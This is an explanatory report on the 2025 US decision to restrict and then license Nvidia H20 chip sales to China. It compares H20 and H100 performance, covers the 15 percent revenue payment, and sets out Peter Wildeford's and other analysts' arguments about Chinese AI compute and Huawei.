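# Peter Wildeford on the 2025 decision to allow Nvidia H20 chip sales to China

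## How the H20 was designed, banned and allowed again

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with its computing speed reduced to meet US export rules. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and began issuing licenses in August after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for its own chip, the MI308. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster, was among the critics of selling such chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several officials defended the sales.

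Wildeford worked as a data scientist before moving into research and policy. Wildeford co-founded the research organization Rethink Priorities and the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to the IAPS staff page *Peter Wildeford*. Wildeford was still at IAPS in mid-2025, when the podcast aipolicypod gave the title as Chief Advisory Executive. Wildeford is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which builds bipartisan support for policies that "prepare America for AI superintelligence", according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from the research training program MATS. The same profile lists Wildeford among the top 20 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores predictions about public events.

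Wildeford's view of the H20 decision is known mostly from short remarks that other writers quoted. In April 2025, while a planned restriction on the chip was stalled, *AI #111*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, quoted Wildeford as confident that any Western failure to outcompete China would be "self-inflicted". The remark does not name the H20, but Mowshowitz quoted it in a discussion of the chip. In August, *AI #129* quoted Wildeford attacking Aaron Ginn, a *Wall Street Journal* contributor and, by Wildeford's account, an official Nvidia partner, for "making up fake facts about Chinese chips". In December, Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* quoted Wildeford on the H200, a stronger chip of the same generation. Wildeford agreed that selling it would give China chips about two years ahead of what it can make and would do little to slow China's own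 chip development. Mowshowitz himself compared the H200 with the H20, calling H200 sales "way, way worse". None of Wildeford's three remarks addresses the 15 percent payment.

### Training, inference and memory

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers by running enormous quantities of text through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Both require computing power, or "compute", but they rely most heavily on different parts of a chip.

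During training, a chip processes thousands of words at once, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications. How fast it can multiply usually limits its speed. During inference, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to read through the model's numbers again for every token and does little arithmetic with each number, so the limit is more often memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory each second.

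A model of 70 billion numbers, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, so it can go through the whole model about 57 times a second. Each token takes one full pass, which limits the chip to about 57 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Companies that run models soften this limit by handling many users in one batch, because a single pass through memory then serves all of them. Arithmetic speed matters more as the batch grows, so the difference between "training chips" and "inference chips" is one of degree.

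### What the export rules measured

The United States first restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in the summer of 2022. On 31 August, Nvidia told investors that the government had blocked exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China with immediate effect, according to a timeline by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus. A general rule followed in October. It covered only chips that met both of two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate of data exchange with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The rule included data exchange because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia could therefore avoid the restriction by slowing the links alone. It kept the arithmetic speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

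In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that route by dropping the test of link speed and relying on two measures of arithmetic:

- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export license, meaning the department's permission to sell it abroad.
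- Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a lower score can still need a license if its density is high enough.

According to ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank, Washington used the second measure to keep China from getting products made with an advanced production process, which manufacturers need to deliver a lot of computing power from a small area. A density limit also stops a company from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each score below the threshold.

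The H20 passed both tests narrowly. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 times 16). For chips of its moderate density, the rule began to apply at 2,400. The H100, a chip of the same generation with the same size of silicon, scores more than 15,800, so Nvidia had removed about 85 percent of the computing performance. Neither test counted memory bandwidth, so the company had no reason to cut it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip designed specifically to comply with the rule.

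*Ban the H20*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, attributes officials' decision not to limit memory to a belief that progress in AI came chiefly from training ever larger models. On that view, a limit on arithmetic would restrict training, and a chip good mainly at inference was an acceptable export. By early 2025 that belief had weakened, because developers were getting better results from models that did more computation during inference.

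### The April license requirement

The H20 became an urgent issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used H20s among other chips, released a chatbot whose quality surprised American observers. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20, and Chinese technology companies began to stockpile it.

For a few days in April, the H20 seemed likely to avoid new restrictions. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that officials had spent months on a restriction and had it ready to issue that week. On Friday 4 April, Huang attended a dinner at Donald Trump's Florida club that cost a million dollars a head, and afterwards the White House put the plan on hold. The evidence that the dinner changed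 policy is slight. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan described the hold, but only one linked it to a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centers, and the reporters could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third person attributed the earlier delays to a staff shortage, after cuts and resignations, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls.

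The reprieve ended on 9 April, the day of the NPR report. According to Nvidia's 15 April filing, the government told the company that day that exporting the H20 to China now required a license, and added on 14 April that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's speed of communication with other chips or its memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had ignored.

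The government restricted the H20 without issuing a new general rule. US law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product needs a license. The Institute for Progress had urged that step in April, and later added a note to its paper saying that the license requirement had made the recommendation unnecessary. Most accounts call the measure a ban. Formally it was a license requirement, but the government granted no licenses for almost four months.

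Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge against its earnings for inventory and purchase commitments. The company held chips and parts meant for China that it could not easily sell elsewhere. When it reported its results in May, the charge had come down to $4.5 billion because it had found other uses for some of the material. Kahn (2025), in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough …*, described the charge as accounting for lost sales, but those were a separate and larger loss.

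The size of the blocked trade is harder to determine because reports described it differently. Feng and Allyn, citing the technology publication The Information, wrote that leading Chinese companies had "purchased" $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The Institute for Progress described what appears to be the same batch, more than 1.3 million chips worth over $16 billion (about $12,000 each), as still awaiting export. Nvidia's accounts support the second description. They show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter before the requirement took effect, and another $2.5 billion that the company could not ship before the quarter ended. Much of the $16 billion therefore consisted of orders that had not been delivered.

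### From a promise to a price

According to the research firm Rhodium Group, Huang met Trump again on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that licenses would be granted. The change also covered AMD's MI308. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the change came three months after the ban and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied it to trade talks with China.

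Rhodium Group interprets the reversal as an attempt to return to the policy before October 2022, when the US government was content to let China buy chips somewhat behind the best. That may describe the thinking correctly, but the legal change was much smaller. The 2023 thresholds still applied to stronger chips, and Nvidia now needed a license to sell the H20, which it had not needed before April. Officials could refuse, delay or charge for that license.

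*The New York Times*, in a passage reproduced by the blog Moon of Alabama (2025), reported that the administration had publicly given the green light in July but "did not actually issue the licenses". Huang went to the White House on Wednesday 6 August and agreed with Trump that the government would receive 15 percent. The Commerce Department began to issue licenses two days later, more than three weeks after Nvidia's announcement.

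The *Financial Times* revealed the payment that weekend, and Trump confirmed it at a press conference on Monday 11 August, saying that he had first asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Under the terms made public, Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, AMD would pay the same share on the MI308, and both would get export licenses. The companies would owe this share regardless of their profit. On the $16 billion of orders reported in the spring, it would have come to $2.4 billion.

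Export control specialists told the *Financial Times* that no American company had ever agreed to give up part of its revenue for a license. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, calls the arrangement an export tax in effect, though neither the companies nor the administration used the term, and its legality was immediately disputed. Fortune (2025) found analysts who saw it as a one-off product of the trade negotiations. Some of the officials who spoke to The Wire China (2025) doubted there was any strategy behind it. They attributed the deals to a vacuum inside the administration, where export controls had to wait until the president had finished dealing with trade.

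In late August Nvidia told investors that some of its Chinese customers had received licenses in the preceding weeks, but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. It also said that the US government had not yet published a regulation implementing the 15 percent payment. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, contrasted this uncertainty with Huang's estimate that the Chinese market was a $50 billion opportunity. By then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia needed more than US permission to sell it there.

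## Wildeford on what the H20 can do for Chinese AI labs

On 6 August 2025, the day Huang and Trump agreed on the 15 percent payment, Wildeford (2025) argued in the newsletter *The Power Law* that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Huawei "aren't defeating US export controls". Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, develops AI models, and Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. In the post's subtitle, Wildeford warned that loosening restrictions at that point would "surrender America's technological advantage".

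The post appears to be a response to a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article from the day before. In *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, Ginn (2025) wrote that Z.ai's new model, GLM-4.5, matched or beat Western models in coding, reasoning and tool use, and that the company ran on only eight H20s. Ginn concluded that the controls were counterproductive. On X, Wildeford referred to Ginn's "fake facts" and linked to a blog post criticizing the article.

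Wildeford gave no figure for the H20's speed in the headline, the subtitle or the remark on X, so the technical case for the warning has to come from other writers. In a 1 September post in Wildeford's newsletter, Erich Grunewald argued that computing power still determines who wins the AI race.

Ginn's number is plausible for running one copy of the model. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which take up 355 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory. But Z.ai needed far more hardware to train the model, and would need far more to serve millions of customers. The example also weakens Ginn's conclusion, since it uses American chips, and Washington had stopped their sale to China in April.

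### The H20 beside the H100

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but better on memory. The memory figures come from ChinaTalk, which rounds the H100's bandwidth to 3.4 terabytes a second. The last two rows of the table are calculated for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
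| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Fastest output for a single user | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
| Training time on 10,000 chips | 123 days | 18 days |

The H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) indirectly supports that ratio, saying that the H200, which is similar to the H100 but with faster memory, has over six times the H20's processing power. The H20 cannot be only 28 percent slower than the H100, as some claim, because such a chip would have scored above 11,000 under the 2023 rule, far over the license threshold of 4,800.

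When a chip serves a single user, memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text, because it must read the whole model for each token. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens a second, and the H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, about 48. The H20 is therefore 19 percent faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

That result is close to published estimates. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the H20 would be more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk likewise puts the H20's peak output 20 percent higher, and its wait between tokens 25 percent shorter when the chip handles few users at once. SemiAnalysis made its estimate before the chip launched, so it relied on specifications rather than tests of working hardware.

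The H100 is faster for training, however, because arithmetic speed is the limit there. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to run the model and four to calculate the corrections. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 model of that size, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in 18 days and 10,000 H20s in 123. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the H20's arithmetic units spend less time waiting for memory. A lab would still need up to 67,000 H20s to match 10,000 H100s, and would have to house, power and connect them all.

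### What changes with many users

Commercial services usually run a model for several users at once, and the H20's advantage shrinks as more users share the chip. Both chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for this model. In the 17.5 milliseconds the H20 needs to read the model once, it can compute one token each for about 37 users. With more users than that, everyone's output slows down.

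The H100 takes longer to read the model, about 21 milliseconds, but can do the arithmetic for nearly 300 users in that time. Its total output overtakes the H20's at around 44 users. Under full load, it could in theory produce about 14,000 tokens a second, compared with the H20's 2,100.

This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation occupies. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and reads them again whenever it produces a new one. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for these results and an H20 has 26. In Llama 3, a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up about a third of a gigabyte. An H100 therefore has room for about 30 conversations of that length, too few for its faster arithmetic to give it an advantage, while an H20 has room for nearly 80.

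Operators avoid the problem by spreading one copy of a model over several chips, freeing memory on each. With enough H100s, the H100 regains the advantage. The H20 compares best when conversations are long and each chip serves few of them, so a general claim that it is "better at inference" needs that qualification.

These calculations can't be applied to AMD's MI308, because the public debate about the deal focused on Nvidia's chip and offered little technical detail about AMD's. Fortune describes the MI308, like the H20, as a processor for the Chinese market that was tailored to earlier export controls. AMD confirmed in mid-July that it had Commerce Department approval to continue exporting it, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Washington gave both chips the same terms, which suggests that officials considered them similar products but doesn't show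 that they perform alike.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) says that neither the Nvidia chip nor the AMD chip is cutting-edge or likely to be a "gamechanger" for Chinese AI. Michael Sobolik, writing in The Dispatch the same month, called the H20 a significant upgrade for China's models. The H20's specifications can support either description. The chip is poor for training a large model from scratch but competitive for running one, so its value to a Chinese lab depends on how much of the lab's work is inference.

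### Inference as a part of training

That share has grown since late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that o1 performed better when it had more time, and so more compute, during inference. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025.

Developers build such models partly through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A typical cycle has four steps:

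1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question, and generates many attempts at it.
2. The program scores each attempt.
3. A training step adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.
4. The adjusted model generates attempts at the next problem, and the cycle repeats.

The first step is inference. If the model makes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it generates 640,000 tokens for a single problem, and within each attempt it can produce only one token at a time. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. It can take much more than a quarter of the time, because memory slows it down.

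A lab with a limited number of strong training chips could therefore use H20s for the first step and keep the stronger chips for the third. The two groups of chips would only have to exchange the finished attempts and the updated parameters. Long attempts also favor the H20 because they fill memory with intermediate results. But a lab can generate many attempts in parallel, which makes the H100's arithmetic speed matter more. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text, and the H20 is slow at that earlier training.

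This overlap between inference and training affects the case for restricting the H20. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published two months before the April ban, called restricting such chips vital because AI capabilities increasingly depended on deployment, the running of finished models. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out the opposing view without fully endorsing it. Leicht writes that earlier controls had a narrow aim, and that a ban on inference chips departs from it by trying to limit the use of AI in China, which could provoke Beijing into "erratic action".

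Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction Leicht's argument depends on, because a chip exported for deployment can also help develop the next model. But a government could accept that the H20 helps Chinese developers and still consider the risk of provocation too high to justify a ban.

Chinese companies have also used the H20 more directly for training. Fortune (2025) reported in April, soon after the ban, that they had successfully trained models on it, though it is slower for training than the H100. According to the Institute for Progress, Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The institute thinks this very likely broke US rules, which restrict the use of American chips in supercomputers above a certain size, even if each chip is legal to export. It suspects the same of the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

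### How short of compute Chinese labs are

The best-known evidence that Chinese AI labs need more chips comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, quotes a statement by Liang that ends "chips are the problem" and takes it to mean that access to advanced hardware was DeepSeek's main bottleneck. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), another reply to Ginn's article, cites Liang's admission that chip controls were the company's biggest constraint as a sign that the controls on the H20 were working.

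Liang's admission is weaker support for that last point because it was public by early 2025, when Chinese companies could still buy the H20 freely. It shows that DeepSeek wanted more or better chips than it could get, and the ones it could not buy legally were stronger models such as the H100. DeepSeek would presumably welcome more H20s too, but Liang did not say that they would solve the problem.

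Chinese companies' orders are better evidence about the H20 itself. According to ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most went to China. ChinaTalk adds that orders from ByteDance, Tencent and others jumped after DeepSeek's releases. The 1.3 million chips awaiting export in spring 2025 exceeded the estimate for all of 2024. Some companies were stockpiling because they expected a ban, so the orders overstate what they needed at the time. But they are unlikely to have committed $16 billion to chips they considered useless.

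The capability of those chips depends on the work they were meant to do. In total, 1.3 million H20s match about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. Wildeford's warning about surrendering an advantage is much easier to defend on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

Nvidia could not supply chips on that scale immediately after the reversal. In July, it told Chinese customers that its supply was limited and that it could not quickly raise production because its manufacturer, TSMC, had no spare capacity, S&P Global reported.

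Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* describes inference chips as the bottleneck for China's AI industry and reports that the H20 ban was expected to hamper the rollout of DeepSeek's next model. A company can finish a good model and still lack the hardware to offer it to many customers. H20s would bring such a company users and revenue without improving the model.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* relays reports that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into problems that delayed it. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The episode supports Wildeford's claim that Huawei was not defeating the controls. It is weaker support for keeping the H20 out of China, because the H20's main strength is inference, which DeepSeek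 could still run on Huawei's chips. How far those chips could replace the H20 therefore depended on how many Huawei could make.

In August, Tencent said publicly that it had enough AI chips and no plans to buy H20s, and that it would rely on more efficient software and Chinese chips, according to a press report summarized in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). This contradicts the picture of a shortage, and Tencent may have meant it, since it had bought heavily before the ban. But Beijing was discouraging purchases at the time, and China's internet regulator was investigating whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down, which Nvidia denied. Tencent therefore had good reason to play down its interest in American chips. Its orders in the spring, before that pressure began, are probably a better guide to what it wanted.

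By 2026 DeepSeek depended less on American chips for inference. Its V4 model was the first leading Chinese model optimized for domestic inference chips from the start, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, and eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it by its release day. Accounts of its training differ, but several describe a mix of Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H800, the modified H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

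## Wildeford's answers to Nvidia and the administration

Wildeford's main dispute with defenders of the sales was also about whether China could manage without American chips. In late July 2025, Wildeford described Nvidia as arguing that China had nearly caught up in AI, so the United States should sell it chips "so they can catch up even faster". Wildeford added, "I never understand this argument from Nvidia." Mowshowitz, who quoted the remark in *The Week in AI Governance*, also called the argument false. Wildeford's objection would apply even if China had nearly caught up, because a country with a narrow lead has more reason to protect it.

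The reply does not address half of the defenders' case. Nvidia and several officials also argued that China would get its computing power from Huawei if it could not buy American chips, so a ban would cost the United States sales without slowing China down. Wildeford answered that argument in September.

### The claim that the H20 is obsolete

Trump said on 11 August that the H20 "is obsolete" but "still has a market", according to *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*. Lutnick had made a similar point on CNBC on 15 July, saying China was not getting even America's third-best product.

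Huang was in China that day, and Asia Times quotes him calling Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H20, "terrific" and saying he hoped to sell China better chips later. He was speaking to his customers, but Nvidia's production plans also suggest that Hopper was still current. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reports that Hopper chips would make up a fifth of the four to five million AI chips Nvidia expected to produce that year. Lutnick's ranking is fair for arithmetic speed, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100.

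Wildeford doesn't address the word "obsolete" in any of his quoted remarks. In December, he judged the H200 against what China could make itself. Applying the same test to the H20 means comparing it with Huawei's Ascend 910C, and opinions differ on how the two compare. Fortune wrote in August that Huawei's chips compared favorably with those Nvidia sold in China. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips at RAND, considered the 910C worse than the H20 and too scarce to replace it, according to *AI #129*.

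Both judgments are defensible. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. If that ratio holds for arithmetic, the 910C is about four times as fast as the H20. But it reads about 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, compared with the H20's 4. The 910C therefore looks better for training and the H20 for inference, which is mainly what Chinese companies wanted the H20 for.

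Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, made a more careful case, which Wildeford summarized in July without endorsing. Kratsios wanted to strictly control the most advanced chips and allow sales of weaker ones under strict licensing. Sellers would have to check who their customers were and watch for suspiciously large training runs. Kratsios was less worried about smuggling than about Chinese front companies misusing hardware they had obtained legally.

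Such a system depends on knowing where chips end up, and Wildeford did not trust Nvidia's assurances about that. The company had called building data centers from smuggled products "a losing proposition" because it serviced only authorized products. Wildeford contrasted this with a Reuters report of surging demand in China for repairs to banned Nvidia chips. Such a repair trade could exist only if many banned chips had reached China and could be kept running without Nvidia's help.

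On 28 July, 20 national security experts wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision. They called the H20 a powerful aid to China's most advanced AI work and warned that it could strengthen the Chinese military. There is no good evidence that Wildeford signed the letter, so its arguments can't be attributed to him.

The experts also argued that "more chips for China means fewer chips for the US", according to *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs may disrupt his bigger trade war*. This doesn't apply to the H20s Nvidia already had in stock, but in July the company reportedly ordered 300,000 more from TSMC. Each H20 has as much silicon as an H100, so the order used factory capacity that could have made roughly as many stronger chips. Kratsios maintained that chip supply was no longer a major constraint on American data centers. McGuire later said that Nvidia could barely keep up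 with US demand, which suggests otherwise.

### Dependence on American technology

The administration's main strategic argument was about market share. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wanted to let American companies sell as many chips as possible in China. According to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, Sacks and his colleagues believed this would keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips and hold back Huawei. Lutnick had used the same word in the CNBC interview. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, reported that in late August Huang again stressed the importance of making the American "tech stack" the global standard. The stack consists of chips, programming software, cloud services and AI models.

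Wildeford had attacked Aaron Ginn's article on Z.ai. In a reply to critics carried by Tom's Hardware, Ginn explained how the dependence was supposed to work. Developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that changes suppliers has to rewrite and retest them. Ginn compared an Nvidia chip without CUDA to an iPhone without its operating system. He also wrote that Z.ai's breakthroughs relied on chips more advanced than the H20, which undercuts his earlier use of Z.ai's eight H20s as evidence that the controls had failed.

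People disagree about how hard it is to switch away from Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz wrote that almost any model can run on almost any advanced chip, and that a company could switch within an hour. A reader of the newsletter replied that replacing even the parts of CUDA needed for language models would take months, and replacing the whole package would take years. DeepSeek had trouble training on Huawei's chips but later used Chinese chips for inference, which suggests that dependence on Nvidia is strong in training and weak in inference. This would weaken the administration's argument, because the H20 is mainly an inference chip.

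The plan to make China reliant on the United States also depended on how the Chinese government responded. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's policy as a hedge, in which the government subsidizes a domestic chip industry while Chinese companies keep buying foreign chips. Since Washington could cut off supplies at any time, a pause in the controls gives Beijing no reason to stop its subsidies. Michael Sobolik similarly wrote in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* that people who expected the sales to make Beijing reliant on Washington were ignoring decades of experience. American officials also weakened their plan by announcing it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remarks had come across in Beijing as "insulting".

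Wildeford's closest reply came in an exchange with another researcher, David Manheim, who argued that it matters who uses AI chips and for what, but hardly matters who makes them. *AI #132 Part 2* summarizes Wildeford's answer, which was that chips are not an ordinary commodity and that the United States largely controls who has access to computing power. Sacks wanted to use America's position in chips to win customers, while Wildeford's answer suggests using it to decide who gets the chips at all.

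### Whether a ban helps Huawei

Huang had long argued that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, according to Fortune (2025). By early September, Sacks was saying that China's growing chip production would "soon compete with American chips globally". Wildeford agreed that Chinese companies were "surging production" but said they had "many years to go before they are competing with the US globally".

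The production estimates mostly support Wildeford. The research group Epoch AI, which Mowshowitz quoted in July, reported that Huawei had made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia had legally delivered about a million chips to China. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024.

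McGuire used such estimates to forecast total computing power. The median case uses the high end of the published estimates for Huawei in 2025 and then assumes rapid growth. The aggressive case assumes Huawei's output doubles every year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, in chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
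| Huawei's output, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the aggressive case, Huawei makes 18 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2025 and 40 percent as many in 2027, yet its share of computing power falls because its chips fall further behind Nvidia's in quality. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and under the companies' published plans it would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei planned to release chips in 2026 that were less powerful than its 910C.

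McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, was arguing for tighter controls, but the forecast is generous to Huawei. It is weakest on the source of the dies. TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so the number of finished chips in 2025 is a poor guide to how many China could produce unaided. If many of the dies in those chips came from TSMC, Huawei's position was worse than the table suggests.

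These percentages are a better answer to Sacks's claim about global competition than to Huang's about the Chinese market, because they compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. For China, the more useful comparison is with the 1.3 million H20s that customers had on order in the spring. At 60 percent of an H100 each, 400,000 of Huawei's 910Cs would match about 240,000 H100s. In arithmetic, the H20s on order match 195,000. However, the 910Cs would provide only about a quarter of the H20s' memory bandwidth. Huawei could therefore replace the H20s' modest contribution to training, but not most of their contribution to inference.

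A ban also would not have brought Huawei many extra sales at first, because buyers had already claimed all the 910Cs it could supply, as Heim noted. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban would favor Huawei, because the resulting shortage would enlarge its market and lead the company, which has the money and engineers to respond, to invest more.

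Brookings also points to Huawei's phones and other devices, which are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI services will probably run partly on such devices and partly in data centers. If Huawei's data-center chips become nearly as good as America's, countries full of Huawei devices will have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. Brookings therefore recommends selling China "highly capable" chips, though not the best ones.

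Brookings concedes that the United States will remain a preferred supplier as long as its chips are clearly better, and McGuire's figures show the gap widening. Huawei also can't use extra investment to quickly buy the advanced manufacturing equipment that American and allied controls keep out of China. But a company with guaranteed customers is better able to spend years developing its own equipment. Some supporters of the controls don't deny this. CNAS calls the controls a "speed bump" rather than a brick wall, and Wildeford's "many years" likewise implies a delay.

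### The risk of provoking China

Leicht's argument that a ban could provoke Beijing is a better strategic case for the sales than the administration offered. After 2022, American officials said they were restricting only the most sensitive technology and not trying to hold back China's economy. But China's AI strategy relies on spreading AI through every industry, which takes a lot of inference. Beijing could therefore read a ban on inference chips as an attack on its growth and expect Washington to restrict access to AI models or electrical equipment next.

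Leicht thinks the United States is ahead in a race that is still mainly commercial, so it has little to gain from upsetting the status quo. China could respond to a ban with sabotage, a state-run AI program, tighter controls on critical materials or an earlier move against Taiwan. Yet the ban would delay China by only a few years, because China will eventually make enough inference chips whatever the United States does.

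Leicht's argument is strongest on how Beijing might interpret a ban and weakest on what Beijing would do next, and Leicht admits that those details are unclear. The April 2025 ban is a poor test of the argument because China restricted rare earths a few days earlier that month, in response to American tariffs, and because a ban that lasted three months hardly established a new doctrine.

Some critics proposed renting computing power on H20s to Chinese companies instead of selling them the chips. Leicht likes the idea but doubts it would reassure Beijing, since Washington could switch off the service at any moment.

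Leicht's strongest objection to the sales is that they work against the administration's own goals. China has too few chips to meet its own demand, so it has few to export. Each H20 it imports frees a comparable Huawei chip for sale in foreign markets, where Sacks and Huang most wanted American technology to win.

### What the United States got in return

Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China, in particular to supplies of rare-earth magnets. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on these magnets, most of which China produces. Restoring the supply would have been a real gain, but neither government published terms showing what China had given up in exchange for the H20.

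This justification also conflicts with the other two. China would have no reason to trade magnets for an obsolete chip, and if the sales were meant to make China dependent, Washington should have wanted them even without a concession from China. Treating the controls as negotiable invited further requests. By mid-August China was seeking looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, the component holding back Huawei's production.

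Wildeford's quoted remarks from those months don't address the magnets or the 15 percent payment, though other critics did. Transformer called $2 billion, about 0.03 percent of a year's federal spending, a bad price for American security. The economist Adam Ozimek asked how a tax could reduce the risk if the chip was a threat. Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, both former Trump officials, warned in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025) that this could be the moment America "surrendered the technological advantage", nearly the same words Wildeford had used five days earlier. Mowshowitz also opposed the sales but thought it was an exaggeration to say that they alone would doom the country.

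The payment also had a serious legal problem. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports, set at a small percentage of the cargo's value. The government had called it a fee for using the harbor, but the Court held that a fee must reflect the service an exporter receives, and that the cargo's value did not. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same defect, because the cost of processing a license does not depend on chip sales. The export control law of 2018 separately forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

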